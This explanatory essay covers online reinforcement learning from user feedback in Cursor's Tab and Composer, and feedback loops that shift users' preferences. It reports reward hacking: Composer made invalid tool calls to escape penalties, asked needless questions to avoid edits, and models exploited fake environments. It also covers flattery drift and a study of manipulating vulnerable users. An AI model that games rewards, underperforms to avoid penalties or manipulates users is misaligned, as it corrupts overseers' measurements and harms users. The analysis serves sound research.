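Each time a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, Tab predicts their next change to the code. If the editor shows the prediction, the programmer can accept it by pressing the Tab key or ignore it. According to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025), Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. Many requests shouldn't lead to a suggestion, because the code sometimes contains too little information for even a perfect model to guess what the programmer wants. Wrong suggestions are distracting, so the model also has to learn when to show nothing.

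One option is to filter the model's suggestions. Jain cites an analysis of GitHub Copilot, a rival coding assistant, which found such a filter in 2022. The filter calculated a score from 11 inputs, including the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Cursor's engineers guess that the score estimated the chance of acceptance. They chose instead to train Tab itself to make fewer bad suggestions.

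Jain explains the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is:

$$0.75\,p-0.25\,(1-p)=p-0.25$$

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance therefore has an average reward of 0.15, and one with a 20% chance has an average reward of −0.05. Showing a suggestion is better than showing nothing only if its chance of acceptance is above 25%. The company can set any other threshold t by making the two rewards 1 − t and −t. For a threshold of 50%, they would be 0.5 and −0.5.

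Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the size of the suggestion and the possibility of jumping to another part of the code. Size matters because a flat reward would value a closing bracket as much as ten correct lines, and the bracket is much easier to get right.

### Why the data must be fresh

Cursor trains Tab with a policy gradient method, a type of reinforcement learning based on this formula:

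$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P,\;a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\;R(s,a)\,\big]$$

Here s is the state of the programmer's code, drawn from the situations P that users bring, and a is Tab's action, which is either a particular suggestion or nothing. R is the reward, θ is the model's internal numbers, and J is the average reward. ∇ is the direction in which to adjust those numbers to increase a quantity fastest. The engineers take each action the model chose, find the adjustment that would make it more likely, multiply that adjustment by the reward, and average the results. A positive reward makes the action more likely, a negative one less likely, and zero has no effect.

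The logarithm prevents common actions from dominating the average. Suppose in some situation Tab makes suggestion X 90% of the time and suggestion Y 10% of the time. X appears nine times as often in the data, but the logarithm gives each appearance of X one-ninth the weight of an appearance of Y, so the two have equal influence before they are weighted by reward.

This cancellation works only if the data come from the version the engineers are updating. Suppose an update makes X and Y equally likely, and the engineers reuse the old data. X still appears nine times as often, but each appearance now has the same weight as an appearance of Y, so X has nine times as much influence as it should. Engineers can correct for this by weighting each example by its new probability divided by its old one, much as search engineers weight clicks. But the weights become very large for suggestions the old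 version rarely made, and weighting can't supply reactions to suggestions it never made.

Cursor releases each new version to users and collects their reactions to it. In September 2025, releasing a version and gathering the data for the next update took 1.5 to 2 hours.

Even fresh data can't correct every mistake. If Tab stops making suggestions in some situation, nobody can accept one there, so the model gets no evidence that its suggestions have become good enough to show.

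### Fewer suggestions, about as many accepted

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01.

Suppose programmers accepted 300 of the old model's 1,000 suggestions. In the same period, the new model would make 790 suggestions and programmers would accept about 303, so rejections would fall from 700 to 487. The total simplified reward would rise from 50 to about 106, almost entirely because the model interrupted people less. That is a real benefit, but the figures don't show that Tab wrote more useful code. Jain also doesn't report how much of the accepted code programmers kept.

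GitHub saw a similar pattern without training on live reactions. In November 2025, it described three releases of a Copilot model that, like Tab, predicts a programmer's next edit. The table compares these releases with Tab. The last column multiplies the changes in the first two, treating them as relative changes.

| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Accepted suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
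| Cursor Tab, September 2025 | −21% | +28% | +1% |
| Copilot, April 2025 | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| Copilot, May 2025 | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| Copilot, November 2025 | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

GitHub first trained its model on editing sessions recorded by volunteers inside the company. It then used reinforcement learning in which a large reasoning model graded each suggestion against written criteria. It used developers' live reactions only at the end, in A/B tests that compared how often developers accepted or hid suggestions. GitHub tested nearly thirty candidates over the summer of 2025 before one was good enough to replace the May model.

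The products and their starting points differ, so the table can't show which method works better. But it shows that a company can cut unwanted suggestions without retraining every two hours. GitHub also found that some developers wanted fewer suggestions while others wanted more. A single acceptance threshold can't satisfy both groups, no matter how recent the data is.

### Composer's five-hour cycle

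Composer is closer to a chat model than Tab is. A programmer describes a task in ordinary language, Composer reads files, changes code, runs commands and reports back, and the programmer can then reply. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explained in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how Cursor had begun to update this model from live use.

Software in the editor records how programmers respond to the current version of the model. Cursor collects billions of tokens from these interactions and converts the responses into rewards. It then updates all the model's weights and tests the new version automatically. If the tests show no significant decline, Cursor releases the new version and repeats the cycle. Each cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the data come from the version being updated.

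Cursor tested the results on Composer 1.5 with users who had chosen Auto, a setting that lets Cursor pick the model for them:

| Measure | Change in A/B test |
|---|---|
| Composer's edits remain in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Delay | −10.3% |

Edits that remain in the code are better evidence than accepted suggestions, because a programmer may accept a suggestion and then delete it. But code can remain because nobody has checked it. The shorter delay might partly explain the fall in complaints, since even small delays mattered to Chai's users. Jackson and colleagues do not report margins of error or the starting rates.

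Changes this small are detectable only in a very large product. Suppose 8% of messages express dissatisfaction and a new version reduces that share by 3.13%, to about 7.75%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a test would need roughly 180,000 messages per version, even if every message were independent.

The automatic tests include CursorBench, a set of tasks drawn from the work of Cursor's own engineers. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the median task requires 181 changed lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two well-known public tests. The instructions are also shorter and vaguer, as real requests often are. Cursor scores whether the code works, how good the code is, and how the model behaves towards the user.

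A good test can still miss a gradual decline. Suppose Cursor compared each version only with the one before and allowed a loss of up to half a point. The model could then lose almost five points over ten updates, in about two days, without ever failing the test. Comparing every version with a fixed older one would prevent this, but Jackson and colleagues don't say which comparison Cursor uses.

Test material can also leak into training data. In July 2026, Cursor released Grok 4.5, a model it had built with SpaceX's AI division. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* acknowledges that the training data accidentally included an earlier copy of the company's code, which gave the model an advantage of unknown size on CursorBench. The leak doesn't affect the earlier results for Composer 1.5, but it shows how a company that trains on its users' work and tests on its engineers' work can mix the two.

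### Why simulated training comes first

Composer learns most of its skills before deployment. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes reinforcement learning in simulated Cursor sessions, where the model can edit files and run commands on a virtual computer. Jackson and colleagues write that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it, so they also want live data.

Even the simulation of the computer is imperfect. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, a podcast recorded soon after Composer 2 came out, Cursor's research lead Federico Cassano said that models can sometimes detect that an environment is fake. They then use tricks that earn a higher reward there but that they wouldn't use in production.

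A large advantage of simulation is that the model can attempt the same task many times, so training can compare each attempt with the model's average on that task. Suppose the model succeeds in 12 of 16 attempts. With rewards of 1 for success and 0 for failure, its average is 0.75. Subtracting this average from each reward makes a success count as +0.25 and a failure as −0.75. On a harder task with only 4 successes in 16 attempts, a success counts as +0.75.

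A real programmer normally sees one attempt at a task. If they complain, Cursor can't tell from that session alone whether Composer did badly or the task was nearly impossible. Large batches average out some of this noise, which is why Composer needs billions of tokens for each update. Cassano added that live training wastes computing power, because the processors sit idle while the company waits for users to react.

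Failures also do more harm in live training, where a model that wrecks a project may lose a customer, than in simulation, where it wastes a little computing time. Live training can't build a model from scratch either, because people won't use a bad model for long enough to train it. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied some of the computing infrastructure, called live training the "cherry on top".

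### Two ways to escape a penalty

Live training produced two kinds of reward hacking at Cursor. Both depended on actions that the reward didn't count.

The first involved tool calls, the structured instructions Composer uses to make the editor read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded examples that contained invalid calls, such as those with the wrong format. Jackson and colleagues found that Composer had begun to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, and so avoided a negative reward.

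If success earns +1 and failure earns −1, a genuine attempt at a task with a 20% chance of success is worth 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average. A broken call is worth more, at 0, because it removes the example from the data. When the chance of success is above 50%, a genuine attempt has a positive value and is worth more than a broken call. This matches the pattern Cursor saw.

Training can create the habit without ever rewarding a broken call. Suppose that on hard tasks, 98% of Composer's calls are valid and 2% are broken. Negative rewards make the valid calls less likely. Since the probabilities must sum to one, the broken calls become more likely, and nothing in the data lowers their probability again.

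The missing examples also make the model look better than it is. Out of 100 hard tasks, 20 successes and 80 failures give an average reward of −0.6. If 50 of the failures become broken calls and Cursor discards those examples, the remaining 20 successes and 30 failures give an average of −0.2. The success rate appears to double from 20% to 40%, although Composer completes no more tasks than before.

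Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call earns −1, a genuine attempt worth −0.6 is again the better choice.

The second hack was harder to recognise because the behaviour is often useful. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made. Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't be penalised for code it didn't write. Asking is the right response to an ambiguous request, but the reward also favoured it when the request was clear and the edit was difficult. Jackson and colleagues write that this incentive never reversed because of a quirk in the reward. Without a correction, the share of responses containing edits would have fallen sharply. The team noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward, but they don't give the new formula.

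Tab's reward also gives inaction a value of zero, which works well because a programmer who sees no suggestion can keep typing. But someone who has asked Composer to fix a bug still has the bug after an unnecessary question, so the reward for avoiding the work should be negative. If the penalty were too large, the model would guess when it ought to ask.

The models Meta trained on heart reactions had the opposite problem and asked too few questions. Whether a model learns to ask too many questions or too few depends on what the reward leaves out.

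### Whether users expose the hacks

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking a bigger risk but also harder to get away with. They write that a model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, while real users trying to finish their work will object if the model doesn't help. Each attempted hack therefore becomes something like a bug report.

The argument is plausible for faults that users notice, such as when Composer asks a pointless question or fails to open a file. But Cursor's own examples only partly support it. Cursor caught the excess of questions by monitoring the editing rate, and Jackson and colleagues don't say that complaints revealed either hack. The rule that discarded examples with broken tool calls probably discarded any complaints about them too, so those complaints couldn't correct the model until engineers changed the rule.

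Jackson and colleagues also write that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model. That is true by definition, but both hacks arose because the reward didn't capture what users wanted.

Users are much less help with faults they can't see. Suppose Composer writes a program that adds up a company's sales but silently skips any sale without a date. The total looks reasonable, so the programmer keeps the code and says thanks. Cursor would record a lasting edit and no complaint. If someone found the error three months later, Cursor would already have made hundreds of updates that counted the code as a success. A later experiment with simulated users shows that a failure can even please the person it harms.

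Engineers can also catch cheating in simulations. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, published in May 2026, describes exercises in which the model had to rebuild a deleted feature of a program. In one case, Composer found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover a deleted part of the code. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode, the machine-readable form of a program, to reconstruct a missing interface. Cursor's engineers found these shortcuts with AI monitoring tools. Users would not have complained about them and might welcome some of them in real work.

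Simulated tasks can include hidden tests for errors that a programmer would miss, while live use reveals annoyances that nobody thought to test for. Cursor's cycle uses both methods, but an error that programmers miss and the tests don't cover can pass through every update.

### Longer tasks and slower feedback

The five-hour cycle works because most interactions are short. Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect future versions to work in the background for hours before the user returns. Feedback would then be less frequent but clearer, because the user would be judging finished work. Cassano said Cursor was trying to shorten its cycle while it worked out the right settings, but would eventually have to lengthen it.

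Long tasks also make it harder to know what a reaction refers to. If Composer makes hundreds of tool calls and one fails, the error hardly affects the final reward. For Composer 2.5, Cursor therefore inserted a short hint, such as a list of available tools, at the point where the model had gone wrong. It then used self-distillation to train the model to behave as though it had seen the hint, much as Kleine Buening and colleagues did with users' follow-up messages.

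Cursor's announcements of Composer 2.5 and Grok 4.5 don't mention the five-hour cycle, so it is unclear whether the company still uses it. The training data for Grok 4.5 included trillions of tokens from Cursor, many of them from interactions between developers and AI agents, but learning from a large store of past sessions is different from rewarding the current version based on how users react to it. SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026 and renamed it Grok Build on 30 November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

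Other developers have tried parts of the approach. In *Reinforcement learning from developer behaviors*, Dong (2024) claimed that Augment Code, another maker of coding assistants, had improved its completions by learning from how programmers behave in their editors. He compared the gain to doubling the model's size and using ten times as much fine-tuning data, but this is the company's own estimate.

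The open-source project RLinf has published a small imitation of Cursor's method that updates a coding model with 1.5 billion parameters. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* explains that pressing Tab counts as acceptance, while ten seconds without pressing it, or any other edit, counts as rejection. This simple rule penalizes long suggestions that take more than ten seconds to read.

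Since 24 April 2026, GitHub has also trained models on interactions from individual Copilot plans unless users opt out, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026). The change doesn't apply to Business and Enterprise plans, so the new data may represent hobbyists and freelancers better than large companies. The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models starting April 2026* reports that training on data from Microsoft employees had already raised acceptance rates. Neither source describes model updates every few hours.

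### The same cycle in a chat product

A chat company could copy much of Cursor's process. It already records conversations, and a user's next message often arrives within minutes. It would also need on-policy data, and discarding examples would carry the same danger. If it scored a complaint as −1 and dropped every conversation that ended without another message, a reply so bad that the user gave up would count as 0. Training would then favor that reply over one that made the user complain.

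The acceptance threshold is harder to apply to a chat model, because it usually can't stay silent. The threshold could still apply to optional additions, such as an unrequested tip at the end of an answer. The company would reward tips that users took up, penalize those they ignored, and give zero reward for leaving the tip out. But a user can benefit from a tip without doing anything visible, whereas a programmer has to press a key to accept Tab's suggestion.

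Chat also produces less feedback. Users accept or reject every suggestion that Tab shows. If a chat model received 400 million messages a day and users left hearts at Meta AI's rate of 0.1%, the company would collect about 33,000 hearts every two hours and no explicit rejections. Follow-up messages would add more evidence.

The largest difference between code and chat is that code can be checked without relying on anyone's opinion. A program either passes a test or fails it, and the editor can record whether the programmer later deletes what Composer wrote. When someone copies a cover letter out of a chat window, the chatbot's developer can't see whether they rewrote it or whether it helped them get the job. There may be no way to test advice about a quarrel with a friend.

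Frequent updates would make it harder to deal with faults that emerge slowly. OpenAI took about three days to conclude that its April 2025 update to GPT-4o was misbehaving. A company releasing a version every five hours could have released 14 more in that time, each trained on reactions to an already flattering model. It would also have to decide which version to restore, because if each had been only slightly more flattering than the last, going back one version would remove almost none of the flattery.

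## How repeated retraining changes users and their data

Each release changes the feedback a company collects for the next one, whether it updates its model every five hours or every few months.

### Three changes after one release

Suppose people ask a chat model for comments on their cover letters. It gives candid replies 80% of the time and flattering ones 20%. Users approve of 60% of the candid replies and 70% of the flattering ones, so overall approval is 62%. An update then reverses the proportions. If nothing else changes, approval rises to 68% because people see more flattering replies. The company could have predicted this from its old data by weighting each rating of a candid reply by 0.25 and each rating of a flattering reply by 4, much as search engines weight clicks.

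The prediction fails if the update also changes the users. Suppose half of them want encouragement and approve of 90% of flattering replies, while the other half want criticism and approve of 50%. If half the people who want criticism stop using the product, approval of flattering replies rises from 70% to 77%, although nobody has changed their mind. Approval also rises to 77% if everyone stays but the people who wanted criticism get used to flattery and begin to approve of 64% of it. The company therefore can't tell from the overall approval rate whether it lost users it served badly or changed what its users want.

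Reweighting the old ratings corrects only for the change in the replies people see. It can't predict which users will leave or whose tastes will shift, because the old ratings don't show this.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, also separate changes in who uses a system from changes in what a given user wants. They note that neither kind of change is necessarily bad. For example, a good collision alarm changes its own data by preventing collisions. Similarly, someone who learns from a chat model may come back with harder questions.

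### When retraining settles

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) worked out when repeated retraining converges on a stable model. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

In their framework, θ stands for a model's internal numbers and D(θ) for the distribution of data that people produce when the company deploys that model. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures the model's error on a piece of data z. Each round of retraining chooses the model that does best on the data produced under the previous one:

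$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_t)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

A model is stable if it is the best model for the data it produces itself, so that retraining returns the same model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a unique stable model if:

$$\varepsilon<\frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

Here ε measures how strongly the model affects the data. If two models differ by one unit, the data distributions they produce differ by at most ε units. The number γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, so when γ is large, the loss grows quickly as the model moves away from the best one. The number β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the model or the data change.

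In a toy case, a single number, agreeableness, describes a chat model. Users reward an agreeableness of 1 plus half the current model's value. The loss is the squared gap between what users reward and what the model shows, so γ and β are equal and the threshold is 1. The response is 0.5, well below the threshold. Starting from 0, retraining gives 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and approaches 2, halving the remaining distance with each update.

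If the response is 1.1 instead of 0.5, retraining gives 1, 2.1, 3.31 and 4.64, with each step 10% larger than the last. The model never settles, though a real one would eventually become as agreeable as it could be. A response of 0.9 is below the threshold, so the model settles at 10, but after ten updates it has reached only 6.5. A company looking at the first few updates would find it hard to tell this slow convergence from endless growth.

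Retraining can also cycle between models instead of settling on one. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the model is a number between 0 and 1. If the deployed number is at least one half, the best fit to the resulting data is 0. If it is lower, the best fit is 1, so retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever. A company could fall into a similar cycle if users complained about coldness after one release and flattery after the next.

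These results don't carry over directly to chat models, because the proof needs a loss with a single well-defined minimum, which large neural networks don't generally have. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) adapts the framework by making the data depend on a network's predictions instead of its parameters. The original theory also assumes that a model produces the same data whenever the company deploys it. But people have memories, so restoring an old version may not bring back users who have left or undo the tastes that a later version encouraged.

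### Why a stable model may not be a good one

In the toy case, users of the original model wanted an agreeableness of 1. At the stable point, they want 2 and get 2, so the measured error is zero. This error doesn't measure whether 2 is good for them. If a level of 0.5 would help them make better decisions, the company couldn't tell from their reactions.

A model that is stable under retraining also doesn't necessarily have the smallest possible error once its influence on the data is taken into account. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a coin whose bias depends on the prediction. Suppose the chance of heads is 70% if the model predicts 50%, and rises by 0.2 percentage points for every point the model adds to its prediction. Retraining settles at a prediction of 75%, which matches the true chance. A model that predicts 83% has a slightly lower average squared error, 0.183 instead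 of 0.188. Its prediction is too high, since the true chance is then only 77%, but it makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict.

The same incentive could apply to people. A system whose score depends on its users' future behaviour can improve that score by serving them better or by making them easier to satisfy. Perdomo and colleagues show that the stable model and the lowest-error model are close together when the data respond weakly to the model, so the incentive matters most where the model strongly influences the data.

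### When badly served users leave

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, modelled what happens when people leave a system that serves them badly. Each group's size follows a simple rule:

$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)}=\lambda_k^{(t)}\,\nu(R_k)+b_k$$

Here λ is the expected number of users in group k, R is the average error they experience, ν is the share who keep using the model at that level of error, and b is the number of newcomers. The company retrains the model on data from the users who remain. If a group shrinks, it has less influence on the next model, which may then serve it even worse.

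Suppose two groups each gain 1,000 newcomers per round, and the share of users who leave equals the error rate. With an error rate of 10%, each group levels off at 10,000 users. If training then reduces the error rate to 5% for one group but raises it to 20% for the other, the groups level off at 20,000 and 5,000. The company has 25,000 users instead of 20,000, and its average error rate has fallen from 10% to 8%, even though one group's error rate has doubled. *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (2019) makes the point that a shrinking group can improve overall accuracy because it counts for less in the average.

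Retraining can create a gap even between groups that start out equal. In one of Hashimoto and colleagues' simulations, two groups of the same size began with similarly high accuracy. Chance differences then gave one group slightly more influence, and retraining magnified the gap. In most runs, one group rapidly lost accuracy after about 300 rounds.

The researchers also tested an autocomplete system. They trained it on 366,361 tweets, varying the share written in African-American English from 10% to 90%. Mechanical Turk workers retyped ten tweets in either that dialect or Standard American English, rated the system and said whether they would keep using it. The researchers used the 1,000 responses to simulate how the two groups would grow or shrink.

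Distributionally robust optimisation gives extra weight to examples with large errors and doesn't require group labels. Compared with ordinary training in the simulation, it raised median satisfaction in the African-American English group from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share willing to continue from 70% to 85%. The other group's figures fell slightly.

This is weaker evidence than a record of users actually leaving. The workers reported an intention after a short paid task, and the researchers assigned them a dialect to type whether or not they spoke it. The remedy can also be exploited in products that learn from public feedback. Hashimoto and colleagues warn that malicious users can create examples that look like they come from a badly served minority, and robust training would give those examples extra weight.

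### When the system changes what people want

Researchers have studied changing preferences mainly in simulated recommender systems, which choose what people see, such as news articles. Krueger and colleagues built one in which recommending an article always increased a user's interest in similar articles. Users also became more or less likely to return depending on how well the top article matched their interests. The recommender's task was to predict which articles users would click.

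One experiment compared ordinary training with a method that trained 20 recommenders in parallel and, every ten steps, replaced the least accurate fifth with copies of the most accurate fifth. Across 20 runs, replacing recommenders this way made them accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further. Each recommender was trained only to predict the next click, yet the method favoured recommenders that had made their users more predictable. The extra change in interests appeared only among recommenders with more than 60% accuracy.

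A company does something similar when it runs several versions of a chat model and keeps the one with the best results. A version has little time to benefit from changing its users in a brief A/B test, but it has more if the test lasts months. The simulation doesn't show how large the effect would be, because the researchers programmed the changes in users' interests into it.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared recommenders optimized for immediate engagement with ones optimized for engagement over a longer period. It represented each user's tastes as a direction on a circle. Users whose tastes pointed in certain directions made more predictable choices, so a recommender could increase engagement by shifting people's tastes toward those directions.

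The table shows how valuable the chosen items were according to users' tastes at the time, their initial tastes, and the tastes they would have developed if they had seen random recommendations.

| Recommender | Tastes at the time | Original tastes | Tastes after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

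The long-term recommender achieved the most engagement, but the items it recommended had no value when judged by users' original tastes. The short-term recommender also shifted tastes, though less. The third recommender was rewarded for satisfying all three sets of tastes. Its engagement was 30% lower than the unrestricted long-term recommender's, but its choices remained valuable when judged by the other two sets of tastes. This is unsurprising, since it was trained to satisfy them.

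In practice, companies can't observe people's tastes directly, so Carroll and colleagues trained a model on 7,500 short histories of simulated users' choices and used it to predict how tastes would change. Its estimates correctly ranked the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one, but overstated how well the unpenalised long-term recommender served users' original tastes, giving 1.28 when the true figure was −0.08. The researchers also chose a setting where changing users' tastes would benefit the recommender, and they acknowledge that real people's preferences are more complicated.

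The result raises a problem for OpenAI's promise, made after it withdrew the GPT-4o update, to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Measuring satisfaction over a longer period can reveal when people tire of praise, but it can also reward a model for shifting people's preferences toward what it already provides.

### What chat logs show

Logs from real chat products suggest that changes in who uses a product can easily look like changes in individual behaviour. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, followed 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. Across the product, simple factual queries fell from 62.4% to 49.2% of tasks, while requests to write text rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. Shifts in the whole population were about three times as large as those within individual users, mainly because newcomers behaved differently from people who had joined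 earlier.

This study measured what people asked for, not which replies they liked. It didn't test the effect of model updates, and averages can hide people who changed in opposite directions. Still, a company that sees a change in the prompts it receives shouldn't assume that individual users have changed.

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, looked more directly for the effects of updates. They proposed that a chat model learns people's beliefs and repeats them back, and that people then treat the repetition as independent confirmation. In their mathematical model, one AI adviser gives each person's stated belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the adviser's belief a weight of λ₂. With N − 1 people, the group is certain to miss the truth if:

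$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2>1$$

As in the toy case, the loop amplifies itself when the product exceeds 1. With 100 people and both weights at 0.1, the product is exactly 1, so slightly more trust would push it past that threshold. A large user base won't necessarily be misled, because the weight given to each person may fall as the group grows.

The researchers looked for signs of such a loop in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations from 167,062 users over a year. They extracted about 5.4 million concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on the same branch. Their main measure of diversity depends on the size of the smallest branch that contains two randomly chosen concepts. In a tree of a million concepts, diversity is 0.5 if that branch typically holds 1,000 concepts, and 1 if it is always the whole tree.

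The researchers focused on concepts related to morality, politics or religion and checked whether the trend in diversity bent downwards when WildChat switched to a new version of GPT. On the main measure, the trend bent downwards significantly at all three switches they could test, one for GPT-4 and two for GPT-3.5. But at the later GPT-3.5 switch, four of the six measures showed no significant change, and one of those four pointed upwards. Over the whole year, diversity on the main measure fell among GPT-4 conversations and rose among GPT-3.5 conversations.

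Qiu and colleagues also analysed the most active 1% of users, comparing each person with themselves and controlling for time, language and other factors. The estimated effect of updates on diversity was negative for all six measures, but statistically significant for only two. Because the measures use overlapping data, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among six separate studies would be.

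The design attributes a sudden bend to the update, on the assumption that other influences change smoothly. Even if they do, an update also changes a model's abilities and tone, among other things, so a bend can't show that training on users' beliefs caused the loss of diversity. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why the drops occurred and call their evidence preliminary. WildChat is also an unusual sample. Hicke and Tomlinson found that its users most resembled the heaviest users of Copilot and that many of its conversations looked like automated requests.

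Another study of WildChat, *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026), found what may be an opposite effect in how 7,955 users phrased their requests. Most people settled into habits within a few conversations, but those who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 began experimenting again. The two findings may both be true, because people could vary their wording while discussing a narrower range of ideas. However, these users chose when to switch, and the researchers don't claim that the new model caused the change.

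Comparing the same people before and after an update doesn't isolate the update's effect. In *Tailored to you* (2026), an experiment with personalised chatbots, participants in every condition felt closer to the chatbot over successive sessions. A company that released an update during such a period could mistake growing familiarity for an effect of the update. *The Day My Chatbot Changed* (2026) compares public reviews of different versions of Character AI, a companion app, but doesn't track individual reviewers, so a change in ratings may reflect a change in who wrote reviews.

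The evidence that updates change what chat users want is suggestive at best, because none of these log studies randomly assigned people to get updates or not.

### Keeping some users on an older model

A company could run that experiment by keeping a small, randomly chosen group of users on an older model for several months. Qiu and colleagues note that AI companies are well placed to run randomised studies of this kind.

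A held-out group can reveal changes that a series of ordinary A/B tests would miss. In the toy case, people who use a model with agreeableness of 1.5 want 1.75. In a test between those two levels, they will prefer the update, and the same will happen in the next test, because each one begins with users whose tastes the previous version has already shaped. A held-out group that stayed on the original model would still want 1, so the company could compare it with everyone else to see how far tastes had moved in total.

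The company could show both groups the same pairs of candid and flattering replies, so that it compares their tastes rather than the replies they usually see. If people who had received the updates chose flattery more often, their tastes might have changed, or the people who disliked flattery might have left. The company would also need to count how many of the people originally assigned to each group had left.

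In a large product, the held-out group can be a small share of users. Suppose 40% of users normally return after a month. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of one percentage point, the company would need about 19,000 people in the held-out group, if the comparison group were much larger. Measuring changes among people who want a particular kind of reply would require a larger held-out group.

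The main drawback is that users kept on the older model miss real improvements. The company would still have to give them urgent safety fixes, so the older model would be a less fixed reference. The comparison would also measure the combined effect of every change since the split. To isolate the effect of user feedback, the company would need another group whose model received the same updates but was trained without the feedback reward.

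### Varying replies and limiting updates

Randomly varying replies solves only the problem of missing evidence. If candid replies have fallen to 1% of the total, the company has little data on how people react to them. It could show candid replies in a randomly chosen 5% of conversations and record the probability of each choice to weight the reactions correctly. This would show whether people still liked candour, but the other 95% of conversations would continue to shape their tastes.

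When retraining goes back and forth, varying the model can help. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) studies systems that choose at random from a mixture of models. The mixture is stable if no single model would have done better on the combined data. Such mixtures can exist however strongly the data respond to the model. In the example that alternated between 0 and 1, a company could use 0.49 half the time and 0.50 the other half. The best answer for the resulting data would be 1 half the time and 0 the other half, so the best single answer for the combined data would be 0.50, almost the same as both models. A stable mixture is not necessarily good for users.

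Krueger and colleagues tried moving recommenders between separate groups of users so that no recommender could benefit from changes it had caused earlier. This worked in two very simple tests but not in their news simulation.

Limiting the size of each update gives the company more time to notice a problem. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) describes the choice between releasing a new model and collecting more data from the current one. Releasing too soon can shift the data so much that retraining doesn't settle, but the company has to release updates to reach a stable model.

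Smaller updates prevent some kinds of instability. Suppose users react against the current model, and the level of agreeableness they reward is 1 minus 1.5 times the model's current level. If the model starts at 0 and each retraining moves it all the way to the rewarded level, it goes to 1, −0.5 and 1.75, and the swings keep growing. If each update moves it only a fifth of the way, it goes to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.35 and settles at 0.4. But if users reward 1 plus 1.1 times the current level, smaller updates only slow the growth in agreeableness.

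The effect of the limit therefore depends on which model it is measured from. Suppose the company adds a penalty equal to the squared distance from the latest version. With a response of 1.1, agreeableness still grows without end, in steps that get 5% larger each time. If the company measures the same penalty from the original model at 0, agreeableness settles at about 1.1. The Kullback–Leibler penalty used in training chat models works similarly, so it can't prevent gradual drift if each release becomes the reference for the next. A fixed reference limits drift, but it also holds back useful changes and gives lasting influence to whatever the company thought was right when it chose the original model.

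## An experiment in which models learned to manipulate vulnerable users

A fixed reference limits how far a model drifts on average, but the model's behaviour can still change greatly for a few people. Williams and colleagues trained a chat model on simulated thumbs ratings and found that it learned to encourage harmful behaviour in a small group of users while giving everyone else sensible advice. According to a workshop version of the study, *Targeted Manipulation and Deception Emerge in LLMs Trained on User Feedback*, earlier work on language models had documented only relatively mild sycophancy.

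### Simulated users and simulated thumbs

The chat model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already had safety training. In each round, it held thousands of conversations with simulated users, and a second language model rated its replies on a scale of 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The researchers labelled the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth thumbs-down. They chose conversations by rank because language models were bad at imitating real users, who give feedback only occasionally. They then trained the chat model on the labelled conversations with KTO and began the next round with the new version.

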